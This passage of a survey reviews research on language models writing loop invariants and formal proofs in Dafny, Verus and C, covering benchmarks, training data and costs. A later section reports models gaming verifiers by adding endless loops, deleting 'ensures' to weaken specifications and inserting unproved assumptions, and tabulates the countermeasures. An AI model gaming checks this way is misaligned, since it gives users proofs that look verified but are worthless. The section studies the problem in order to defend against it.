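Weaker models did better with the specialised agent than with the general one, while stronger models did worse. But the specialised agent was limited to 20 steps or 20 minutes, and with Sonnet 4.5 it cost $1.50 per task, compared with $5.60 for the general agent. The stronger models may have done better with the general agent because it could spend more, as well as because its instructions were simpler.

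Memorised proofs probably don't explain the high scores. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the tasks from Atmosphere, an operating system that wasn't public when Yang and colleagues began their tests. Models also completed 33 proofs in an operating system project that human experts had not yet finished.

The Kubernetes controller was the hardest project. Its tasks average more than 2,000 lines of specification, and many concern a distributed system that changes state as messages arrive. The ExVerus paper notes that where Sonnet 4.5 failed on a controller proof, the human proof used an inductive invariant. Such an invariant must still hold after every possible step of the system, so the difficulty is the same as with a loop invariant, except that the system has many more kinds of step.

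### Concurrent programs

When threads share memory, an invariant must also hold whatever the other threads do. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 75 proof gaps from concurrent Verus code. Of these, 33 require a proof that one step of an abstract protocol preserves the protocol's invariants. The other 42 concern atomic operations, which read or change a shared value without interruption. For these, the model must add annotations that track which thread has permission to use which memory, and keep that record consistent with the shared value.

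Four coding agents, all using GPT-5.6 Luna, each filled between 56 and 64 of the 75 gaps. The seven gaps that no agent filled all involved atomic operations. In a follow-up, two of the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead and filled five of those seven.

Ribeiro and colleagues also removed all the selected proofs from each of 17 modules at once. The agents completed only five to eight modules, which the researchers take to mean that coordinating several repairs is harder than making them separately. But even an agent that filled each gap independently with 80% probability would complete only about seven modules, because most contain several gaps. The agents also had the same 20 minutes for a whole module as for a single gap.

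### When nobody supplies the lemmas

The 94% success rate on VeruSAGE depends partly on the helper lemmas in the task files. Yang and colleagues reran the 460 tasks whose human proofs used at least one of these lemmas, this time with the lemmas removed. Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 71% to 57%, and Opus 4.5's from 92% to 87%. Opus 4.5 could usually divide up a proof itself, but at an average cost of $52 per task. It proved only 41% of the Kubernetes controller tasks in this group, at $96 each.

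*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) removes the human-written proof in stages. One of its examples checks that an array is sorted and that no value occurs more than twice. The code is short, but its original proof uses 17 lemmas. Several of them rely on a lemma that the number of times a value occurs in two joined sequences is the sum of its counts in each. At the first of 24 levels, the model has to prove a single lemma, with nearly everything else in place. Later levels remove the proofs of more lemmas, and then their statements too. At the last level, the model has only the code and specification.

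This method produces 819 such series, with 10,095 levels in total, from six Verus projects. Silva and colleagues tested agents on a sample of 60 series. The strongest agent solved the last level in 52 of them, but they estimate that it could reliably solve only 35% of all the levels in the sample.

The two figures differ so much because most failures were in long series and the second figure counts every level equally. By design, the sample includes the longest series from each project. Those six series contain half of the 2,784 levels, and one of them has 894. The 35% therefore reflects agents' difficulty with a few very large proofs rather than failure on most functions. The limit of $5 per attempt may also have stopped some proofs early, since Opus 4.5 spent much more without lemmas.

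When GPT-6 Sol succeeded, it usually divided the proof differently and rarely recreated the missing lemmas. A benchmark that compares a model's lemmas with the human ones would therefore reject many valid proofs.

Proving each function separately can still leave work undone if several functions rely on the same fact. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests this in Lean, a proof assistant, with 43 software repositories containing 2,705 specifications. The agent writes both the code and the proofs, and a repository counts as solved only if every specification has a proof. The best agent solved 27 repositories but proved no specifications in the hardest ones.

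Ye and colleagues found that the unsolved repositories often depended on invariants that span several modules, or on rules that every part of a protocol must follow. The agents tended to try to prove each specification separately instead of building a library of shared lemmas. In the harder repositories, they also rewrote code in ways that broke proofs elsewhere. Lean relies much less than Verus on an automatic solver, so the success rates don't apply to Verus, but Verus projects also need shared invariants. VeruSAGE scores each function on its own, so it can't fully measure this weakness.

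## Can small models be trained to write useful invariants?

The best scores for Dafny and Rust come from large commercial models, which cost more per proof and can't run on an organisation's own computers. Small models can run there, but they write poor invariants unless trained for the task. Training often doubles the success rate of models with a few billion parameters, and in some tests the gain is much larger. The trained models still write fewer correct invariants than GPT-5.2, and they do far worse than the best coding agents on proofs about large systems.

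### Why a correct invariant can be a bad example

Training requires programs paired with invariants, and few people write such programs. DafnyBench found only a few hundred usable programs on GitHub. For C programs, UAutomizer's proofs can supply more invariants. In Quokka, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on invariants from these proofs, but UAutomizer then verified 431 of the model's 866 invariants, up only slightly from 419 before training.

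Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, blame the quality of the training data. They give this example:

```
x := 0
y := 100
while y > 0 do
    x := x + 3
    y := y - 5
assert x > y
```

UAutomizer's invariant joins 21 cases with "or", three of which are

$$(42 \le x \land 26 \le y) \lor (45 \le x \land 21 \le y) \lor (48 \le x \land 16 \le y)$$

Each case leads to the next, since one iteration changes 45 to 48 and 21 to 16. The invariant is correct, but it just lists the steps of this one run. If y started at 1,000, an invariant of this kind would need about 200 cases.

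The equation 5x + 3y = 300 can replace the 21 cases. Each iteration adds 15 to 5x and subtracts 15 from 3y, so the equation stays true. When the loop ends, y is at most 0, so x must be at least 60. If y starts at 1,000, only the right-hand side changes, to 3,000. A model can learn from the equation how the two updates determine the invariant, while from the 21 cases it mostly learns constants that depend on how UAutomizer happened to find its proof.

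### WONDA: rewriting the verifier's invariants

Pinto and colleagues define a good training invariant as one that isn't simply "true" or "false", holds in every run, is short, and is useful. They call an invariant useful if UAutomizer can prove the assertion from it, and if doing so while checking the invariant in parallel takes less time than proving the assertion directly.

Their system, WONDA, produces such invariants in four steps:

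1. **Collect.** UAutomizer verifies a set of training programs, which yields 4,000 raw invariants.
2. **Normalise.** A program removes unnecessary brackets, type conversions and comparisons that are always true, such as n ≤ n. In the example, this shortens the invariant from 603 characters to 441 but leaves all 21 cases.
3. **Rewrite.** Kimi K2 Thinking, a much larger model, writes four simpler versions of any invariant longer than about 20 characters. The prompt suggests replacing lists of cases with ranges or equations and dropping redundant facts.
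4. **Check.** UAutomizer tests whether each version is true and proves the assertion, and measures the time.

About 55% of the rewritten invariants passed. The final set has 7,284 examples, and its invariants average only 16 tokens. WONDA keeps correct and sufficient invariants even if they don't save time. Invariants that don't save time make up 62% of the examples, so the training set doesn't fully meet its designers' definition.

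Pinto and colleagues tested the trained models on 123 hard problems. Each problem is about one loop in a C program that UAutomizer needed more than 15 seconds to verify. Each model proposed one invariant per problem. The last column, which includes the model's response time, assumes that UAutomizer also works on the original problem in parallel and that the faster method counts.

| Model | Correct invariants (%) | Faster proofs (%) | Average time (s) |
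|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.5 → 27.9 | 12.2 → 14.1 | 183.0 → 174.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8 → 44.4 | 11.1 → 24.7 | 185.7 → 165.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8 → 42.8 | 10.8 → 21.7 | 181.7 → 166.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.3 → 43.4 | 13.6 → 18.4 | 183.6 → 162.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 → 45.5 | 5.4 → 18.4 | 186.4 → 169.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4 → 31.4 | 7.3 → 16.0 | 186.9 → 169.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 58.0 | 27.4 | 167.6 |
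| GPT-5.2, untrained | 72.4 | 37.1 | 163.4 |
| UAutomizer alone | – | – | 193 |

Among the Qwen models, the 4-billion-parameter model gained the most, and the larger ones were no more accurate after training. The smallest didn't write more correct invariants. PROTON's fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model also added nothing in the termination tests, so very small models may be unable to learn this task well.

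The 14B model matches GPT-5.2 only in average time. GPT-5.2 wrote correct invariants for far more problems and sped up twice as many proofs. Without the models' response times, GPT-5.2 would average 155.6 seconds and the 14B model 162.1, so a faster connection or server could put GPT-5.2 ahead. The average also depends heavily on 20 problems that UAutomizer couldn't solve in 600 seconds, because solving one more of them can lower it by almost 5 seconds. In three runs, the 14B model solved four, four and two of these problems, while GPT-5.2 solved three, two and three.

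The next table shows how each stage of data preparation affected the percentage of Qwen3-4B's invariants that were correct. The easy problems are those that UAutomizer solves within 15 seconds.

| Training data | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 42.3 |
| Raw invariants | 29.3 | 26.9 |
| Normalised | 33.1 | 34.5 |
| Rewritten and checked | 44.4 | 50.8 |

Training on raw invariants made the model much worse on easy problems, partly because more of its answers were badly formed. This probably helps explain Quokka's tiny gain. Rewriting the invariants made the largest difference, but the rewritten set often includes several versions of one invariant, so both variety and brevity may have helped.

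WONDA can also find a pattern that UAutomizer's proof obscures. One test program divides integers by repeatedly doubling a and b, which start at 1 and y. UAutomizer took 214 seconds and produced an invariant with 18 cases. The trained 8B model found the relation a × y = b, and the proof took 5.4 seconds, including the time the model took to answer.

### Training on deliberate mistakes

WONDA's examples contain only correct invariants, but a model that has to repair its own mistakes may also need examples of wrong ones. DafnyPro's trained models learned from failed attempts by larger models. In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) instead create the failures automatically.

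They start with 1,600 verified Dafny programs from a synthetic dataset and apply 26 kinds of change to the invariants, such as deleting a clause, tightening a bound, altering the range of a `forall`, copying a clause from another loop or breaking the syntax. They then run Dafny on each altered program and discard the change if the program still verifies or Dafny times out. Otherwise, the altered program and Dafny's error message become the prompt, and the original invariant becomes the correct answer.

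In one program, a loop goes through a list with the invariant `0 <= idx <= |items|`. Changing the second `<=` to `<` makes the invariant fail after the last iteration, and also on entry if the list is empty. To get an example with two changes, King and Koutavas alter the failed invariant again, perhaps by breaking its syntax, and keep the original invariant as the correct answer.

One study fine-tuned Gemma-4-E4B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and tested it on 472 DafnyBench programs that need loop invariants. The study removed only the invariants from these programs and kept the assertions, so its scores aren't comparable with the usual DafnyBench scores.

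| Training examples | Number | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.1% | 16.5% |
| None, with step-by-step reasoning | – | 26.7% | 42.8% |
| One change | 6,000 | 36.7% | 39.8% |
| Two changes | 6,000 | 43.0% | 46.0% |
| Four changes | 6,000 | 44.7% | 46.2% |
| Invariant removed completely | 3,000 | 44.3% | 45.6% |
| All of the above | 21,000 | 48.1% | 50.4% |

The model learned significantly more from examples with two changes than from examples with one. The further gain from four changes could be due to chance. King and Koutavas suggest that examples with several changes may resemble real mistakes more closely, or may require the model to write more of the answer itself. They tested neither explanation, but the second fits the results better. With only one change, the prompt usually contains most of the correct invariant. When the invariant was missing entirely,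 the model learned about as much from half as many examples.

Training on the mutants mainly improved the models' first answers, although it was meant to teach repair. Four extra attempts raised the trained models' scores by at most 3.1 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the untrained model. Each training example covers only one repair, so the training included no examples of making progress over several rounds.

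Training on all the examples combined was significantly better than training on only missing invariants when the model had five attempts. It also took about seven times as many training steps, which could account for part of the gain. The highest Gemma score, 50.8% on the first attempt, came from the same data with more trainable parameters. The method also worked for Qwen3.5-4B, whose first-attempt score rose from 9.3% to 53.6%.

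### VeruSyn: millions of programs and a few thousand transcripts

Verus is newer than Dafny and has even less public code for models to learn from. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that nearly all the open-source systems verified with Verus together contain under 200,000 lines. The paper's system, VeruSyn, therefore uses a model to write the programs as well as the proofs.

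The researchers first train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 verified programs. Each training prompt ends with a Rust program that needs a proof. When the researchers later supply only the start of this prompt, the model invents a program and writes its proof. They stop generating programs when 95% of the latest 500 are near-copies of earlier ones. To cover more of Verus's features, experts also write about 1,000 short programs based on the official tutorial, and the model generates thousands of variations on each.

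Two rounds produced 43.2 million programs. Removing duplicates left 14.7 million, and Verus accepted 7.7 million of these, some after one round of debugging. A later version of Verus required further changes, which left 6.9 million.

Verus can accept answers that are unsafe to train on. The model sometimes turned a postcondition into a precondition, which left nothing to prove, or added an unproved assumption. A separate checker rejects such answers. Without it, according to the researchers, each round of training makes the model more likely to produce them.

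VeruSyn's other source of training data is much smaller: 4,557 transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working on proof tasks in a coding agent. They cover successful proofs and individual repairs, with the reasoning behind each step. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on both sources and tested it on 560 VeruSAGE tasks and the 150 small programs in VerusBench.

| Training data | VeruSAGE, 100 answers | VerusBench, one answer | VerusBench, 100 answers |
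|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 3% |
| 6.9 million programs | 15% | 57% | 79% |
| 4,557 transcripts | 35% | 18% | 47% |
| Both | 39% | 18% | 75% |

For systems code, training on a few thousand transcripts helped far more than training on millions of short programs. The transcripts came from a stronger model, and many showed it working on real systems, so the benefit can't be attributed to reasoning alone. On small programs, the short programs helped more. Adding the transcripts to the training data cut the success rate of a single answer on these problems from 57% to 18%, though the model nearly recovered when allowed 100 answers.

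### Learning to write counterexamples

Sun and colleagues use much less data to train QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, for their system TopoVerus. The model learns to explain a failed proof with a counterexample before repairing the proof. It writes the counterexample directly, without the solver query or test that ExVerus uses.

The first training stage uses 461 repairs of 249 programs. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the failed proof, Verus's error and the correct proof. It writes a concrete state, traces what happens next and explains which condition fails. The model being trained learns to produce this diagnosis and then the correct proof.

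The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight repairs for each prompt, and training favours those with higher rewards:

$$R = S_{\text{safe}}\left[G_{\text{format}}\left(R_{\text{pass}} + \lambda_{\text{dep}}R_{\text{dep}}\right) + \lambda_{\text{format}}R_{\text{format}}\right]$$

S<sub>safe</sub> is 0 if the repair changes the code or specification and 1 otherwise, and R<sub>pass</sub> is 1 if Verus accepts the proof. The two format terms favour answers that include a counterexample, and the λs are fixed weights. R<sub>dep</sub> gives partial credit for writing the right invariants in a sensible order:

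$$R_{\text{dep}} = \frac{\text{correct invariants included}}{\text{correct invariants in the reference proof}} \times \frac{\text{dependencies in the right order}}{\text{dependencies between those included}}$$

One invariant depends on another if every inductive set that contains the first also contains the second. In the two-phase loop from an earlier section, the rising-phase clause depends on the flat-phase clause. If the model wrote the flat-phase clause before the rising-phase clause but left out the bound x ≤ 100, R<sub>dep</sub> would be 2/3. If it wrote the rising-phase clause first, R<sub>dep</sub> would be 0. The order doesn't affect the proof, but Sun and colleagues want the model to establish basic facts before it diagnoses errors in facts that rely on them.

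The next table shows success rates on 471 problems from seven benchmarks, with up to ten rounds of repair.

| Version | Each problem counts equally | Each benchmark counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary reasoning | 39.3% | 35.0% |
| Trained on counterexamples | 50.5% | 48.1% |
| + reward for passing Verus | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| + reward for order | 61.6% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.9% | 51.6% |

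TopoVerus's lead over Sonnet 4.5 shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.4 when the benchmarks are weighted equally, because 266 of the problems are rewritten VerusBench programs, on which TopoVerus does well. Equal weighting also shrinks the benefit of rewarding order, which almost disappears when the model gets three tries, at 61.5% with that reward and 61.4% without it.

The counterexamples also help other models. Sun and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 diagnoses of 118 failed proofs from different versions of their model. Sonnet repaired 31.4% of the proofs when the diagnoses used ordinary reasoning and 39.0% when they included the full version's counterexamples.

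### Training, more answers or a larger model?

For Verus, generating more answers doesn't make up for a lack of fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without fine-tuning proved 19% of the VeruSAGE tasks with up to 600 answers, including repairs, while the fine-tuned model proved 39% with 100. For Dafny, longer reasoning closes more of the gap. Gemma without fine-tuning reached 42.8% with reasoning and five attempts, close to the 45.6% of the version fine-tuned on missing invariants, but it generated far more text for each program.

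The VeruSyn study also compares costs with those of commercial models. "With repair" means 100 initial answers and up to 500 more.

| Model | VeruSAGE tasks proved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 32B model | 39% | $0.17 |
| Trained 32B model, with repair | 49% | $0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | $8.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with repair | 54% | $39.24 |
| o4-mini, with repair | 24% | $16.93 |

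The trained model with repair proved more tasks than Sonnet 4.5 without repair, at one-thirteenth of the cost. But generating 100 separate answers is a poor way to use Sonnet 4.5. It proved 81% of the full VeruSAGE benchmark, at a lower cost per task, when run in a general coding agent. The full benchmark includes tasks left out here, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large enough to matter. The trained model's cost also excludes training, which used 32 high-end GPUs for about 50 hours after the data was ready.

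### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar programs?

King and Koutavas provide some of the best evidence that small models can be trained to write useful invariants. Training on synthetic programs improved their models' scores on programs that people had published on GitHub. A search found no close matches between the two sets of programs, and the models' low scores before training make it unlikely that they had memorised the answers.

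VeruSyn's model also improved on 560 test tasks from six real systems, all different from the three that its transcripts drew on. Its success rate ranged from 69% for a data-replication library to 10% for the Kubernetes controller, though many of the controller's files were too long for the model to read.

TopoVerus's results on its largest benchmark, 266 rewritten programs from VerusBench, are harder to interpret because some may be renamed versions of programs the model had seen. Sun and colleagues kept their 249 training programs separate from the test problems, but they count VerusBench among the benchmarks similar to the training data. TopoVerus solved 30.2% of 53 VeruSAGE tasks, compared with 75.5% for Sonnet 4.5. TopoVerus's training focuses on loop invariants, which are rare in VeruSAGE.

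## What can go wrong when the verifier accepts the program?

If a model writes a false loop invariant, the verifier rejects it, and the only loss is time. An accepted program can do more damage, because the verifier may have proved something other than what the user wanted. Sometimes the model has changed the problem. In other cases the model left the problem unchanged, but the specification was too weak or the program's integers behave differently from how the verifier models them.

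### A valid proof of a false claim

No invariant can prove x ≠ 703 for the add-7 loop, because x does reach 703. Adding a second loop makes the proof easy:

```
x := 3
i := 0
while i < n do
    x := x + 7
    i := i + 1
while true do
    skip
assert x ≠ 703
```

The command `skip` does nothing, and "true" works as the invariant of both loops. To check the exit condition of the second loop, the verifier assumes that the loop condition is false. The loop condition is `true`, so this assumption is a contradiction, which implies any statement, including x ≠ 703. The proof is valid but worthless, because no run reaches the assertion.

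A language model can get a program accepted by adding an infinite loop. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026), the paper on VeruSyn, shows a Rust function that should return the running maximum of a list. The function's main loop has no invariants, but the model added `loop { assert(true); }` just before the return statement. Verus accepted the function because it did not yet require loops to end.

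The table lists four ways in which a model can get a worthless proof accepted.

| What the model does | Countermeasure | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the code | Strip the annotations and compare the rest with the original | Annotations with side effects |
| Weakens the specification | Compare all preconditions and postconditions | A change to a definition they use |
| Adds an unproved assumption | Search for keywords such as `assume`, `admit` and `external_body` | A keyword missing from the list |
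| Adds an endless loop | Require a termination measure for every loop | An option that switches the check off, such as Dafny's `decreases *` |

Changing the specification was the most common trick in VeruSyn's data. In one case, the model deleted only the keyword `ensures`, so the postconditions below it became preconditions. VeruSyn's checker catches this by comparing a hash of each function's specification before and after the model's changes. Wesselink and colleagues also lock every definition that the specification depends on. RAINFALL and DafnyPro compare the code, which works only when the model receives finished code. If the model has to write the program too, only the specification can stay fixed.

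A more general test is to add `assert false` at the end of the program. If the verifier proves it, then either the preconditions contradict each other or no run gets that far. This test would expose the endless loop above. However, the solver can miss a contradiction, so a program that passes the test may still have one of these problems.

### How often does this happen?

There are few figures on how often models cheat. The VeruSyn paper reports that smaller models are especially prone to it, and Banerjee and colleagues write that cheating inflated earlier results on Dafny benchmarks, but neither paper gives a number. RAINFALL's comparison of syntax trees caught three changes to the code in a test on 170 programs. RAINFALL's prompt specifies exactly where the model may write, so the rate could be higher for systems that let a model rewrite the whole file.

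The best-documented case is the proof that Claude wrote for the doubly linked list of Antoneac and colleagues. An early version contained 75 `assume` statements, each of which Verus takes as true without proof. Claude removed 64 of them in three stages:

- **17** by adding facts to the list's invariant, with five new lemmas, to show that the links never form a cycle.
- **44** mainly by saving the results of the linking step before the solver lost track of them.
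- **3** by giving the solver the specific values it needed.

The remaining 11 all concern the same gap. Claude couldn't prove that following the links visits the nodes in the order given by the abstract sequence that represents the list. Verus's final report was "45 verified, 0 errors", so someone who read only that line would not know that part of the proof was missing.

The number of assumptions is a poor measure of risk, because eleven assumptions do no harm if they are all true, but a single false one can make a proof worthless. Two earlier versions of the proof had only nine and six `assume` statements, but they did not aim for full verification. One had deliberately weak contracts, and the other covered fewer operations.

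### Specifications that are too weak

Even without assumptions or altered code, a proof may establish very little. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, give a precise test of how much a specification requires. For an input x, let

$$A_S(x) = \{\,y : Q(x, y)\,\}$$

be the set of results that the postcondition Q allows. The specification is *strong* if this set has exactly one member for every input that satisfies the precondition. It is *weak* if the set has more than one member for some such input.

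One method in the dataset calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its only postcondition is `result >= 0`. DafnyCert replaced the body with `result := 0`, and Dafny still accepted the method. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. The replacement and this input together prove that the specification is weak, and anyone can check them by running Dafny.

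To prove that a specification is strong, DafnyCert writes a small program that calls the method twice on the same input and asserts that the results are equal. When Dafny reasons about a call, it uses only the method's specification, not its body, so it can prove the assertion only if the specification allows a single result for that input.

Silva and colleagues classified 3,910 verified methods this way and found that 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. That rate is a poor guide to Dafny code in general, because most of the methods come from VeriEquivBench, whose builders asked a language model for one strong and one weak specification per problem. In Dafny-Synthesis, the other source, 51 of 218 specifications (23%) were weak.

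The benchmarks' own labels were unreliable. Among the VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. The Dafny-Synthesis labels, which people assigned, were more accurate. Of the about 185 specifications labelled strong, 19 were weak.

A weak specification can be correct when a method is meant to allow several results, such as a search that may return any position of a repeated value. A strong specification can still be wrong, as in Dafny-Synthesis, where one specification allowed exactly one result for each input, but not the result the task description asked for.

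Weak specifications also occur in serious projects. Silva and colleagues cite a study of IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. Its code handled each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. Researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and the verifier still accepted the system.

A model can do well on a benchmark with weak specifications without being able to write difficult invariants. The ladder method's specification requires hardly any invariant beyond `result >= 0`, whereas an exact specification would require one that describes how many rungs the loop has added so far.

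### Integers and verifier errors

A proof about mathematical integers may not hold for machine integers, as the 32-bit version of the add-7 loop showed. Li and colleagues expect a separate safety check to handle overflow, so someone who uses RAINFALL's answer without that check could rely on a loop that never ends.

The verifier can also be wrong. A Dafny proof depends on Dafny's translation into logic and on the solver Z3, and researchers testing solvers with random formulas have found cases where Z3 gave a wrong answer. Because automatic verifiers carry this risk, SV-COMP penalizes wrong proofs heavily. For deductive verifiers, a weak specification is probably the greater danger, since the verifier's output would not reveal it.

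### Proofs that stop working

A correct proof can also fail later. The solver uses rules of thumb to decide which facts to try and in what order. A new solver version, a different random seed or a small edit elsewhere in the file can change those decisions, and the solver may then run out of time. If it does, the project stops verifying, but a timeout can't make the verifier accept an incorrect program.

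Wesselink and colleagues measured the effect of making Dafny send assertions to the solver separately, instead of several in a single query as it normally does. For a program that searches a graph for groups of mutually connected vertices, separate queries cut the solver's work from 113.2 million units to 5.2 million. For Borůvka's algorithm, which finds a minimum spanning tree, separate queries made the solver run out of memory until the researchers hid some of the facts available to it. In their workflow, a proof therefore counts as finished only when the whole file verifies under Dafny's usual settings.

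They used one version of Dafny throughout, so these results don't show what happens after an upgrade. VeruSyn's dataset lost about a tenth of its programs in the move to a new release of Verus in 2025, even though a language model tried to update those that no longer verified. However, the release had changed the language, for example by making termination measures compulsory, so the loss doesn't measure how unstable the solver is. The same is true of AutoVerus's lower success rate on a newer version of Verus. No one seems to have measured how often model-written proofs fail when only the solver's version or random seed changes.

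Fixed time limits also make results vary, because a slower computer may time out on a proof that a faster one completes. DafnyCert instead limits how much work Z3 does on each strength proof, which makes the result easier to reproduce.

Unnecessary annotations can make proofs more fragile. The verifier has to prove each extra invariant, and the solver then has another fact to consider in later steps. DafnyPro's pruner added about three percentage points on DafnyBench by removing annotations that stopped a proof from working, but it leaves in those that are true and unnecessary. Faria and colleagues measured how much longer repaired programs were than human-written ones, but not how reliably the repaired programs verified.

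The VeruSyn paper compares three proofs, all accepted by Verus, for a function that removes an item from a sorted list. A Verus agent running o4-mini wrote more than 20 lines, working through cases that its prompt suggested. The trained VeruSyn model wrote only two assertions, fewer than the human expert did.

A shorter file isn't always easier to verify. The lemmas that let Wesselink and colleagues hide definitions from the solver added text but reduced the solver's work. Deleting lines could reverse that reduction, so a tool that shortens proofs should measure that work too.

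### Have the models seen the answers?

A memorised invariant still proves its program correct, but a score based on memorised answers is weak evidence of how the model will do on new programs. This is a serious concern for DafnyBench, whose annotated programs were on GitHub before most current models existed.

For C programs, there is a partial defence. SV-COMP publishes the correct verdict for each task but no set of reference invariants, so a model can't simply have memorised the organisers' answers. This makes contamination less likely than on DafnyBench, but it doesn't rule it out:

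- Some of the programs contain human-written invariants anyway, including the 106 that Jansen and colleagues used.
- Verifiers submit invariants as evidence for their proofs, and the competition archives these files publicly.
- Many of the small loops come from earlier research papers, which often print the solution.

The defence also does not help with tests that ask only for a verdict, such as whether a program terminates, because the published verdict is the answer.

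Li and colleagues make a similar argument for RAINFALL. They acknowledge that the models' training data may include the benchmarks together with ranking functions, but argue that no public benchmark contains the assertions that RAINFALL requires. This is a weak defence, because a model that has memorised the ranking function n − i only has to write it in a different form. They also point out that RAINFALL solved 21 more programs than DeepSeek alone, but this doesn't show how many of the 140 programs DeepSeek solved were in its training data.

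New programs provide a better test. AxDafny did much worse on newly translated problems than on DafnyBench, but it also had to write the code for the translated problems, so memorisation explains at most part of the difference.

### Duplicate programs

Li and colleagues removed 93 of the 281 programs in Loopy's termination benchmark, a third of the set, because their syntax trees duplicated those of other programs in it. Duplicates can raise or lower a score, depending on whether the repeated programs are easy or hard. UAutomizer proved termination for 84% of the original set in the Loopy study and 89% of the reduced set in Li and colleagues' test. Differences in UAutomizer's version and time limit may explain some of that change.

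Comparing syntax trees finds only exact copies. A copy with one changed constant would stay in the set, although the same ranking function might work for it and the original. Removing such near-copies requires deciding how similar two programs must be to count as duplicates, and different researchers will choose different thresholds.

### Missing costs

Many studies report how many programs a system solved but not all the money and time it took. VeruSyn's figure of $0.61 per task covers only the model's tokens, not the computer time needed to run Verus on as many as 600 answers. Wesselink and colleagues report verification times and calendar days for their 37 algorithms, but no token costs. Human time can matter too. In the linked-list project, Claude sometimes reasoned for a couple of hours, and a person had to point out what it had left out of the proof.

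RAINFALL's evaluation is more complete, with tokens, prices and running times. It also shows that the choice of measure can change which tool looks faster. On the programs each tool solved, UAutomizer averaged 8 seconds and RAINFALL 57, but this comparison ignores the programs a tool failed on. Li and colleagues also calculate an average over all the programs, counting each failure as 3,600 seconds, twice the time limit. RAINFALL then averages 304 seconds and UAutomizer 760, though these figures depend heavily on the size of the penalty.
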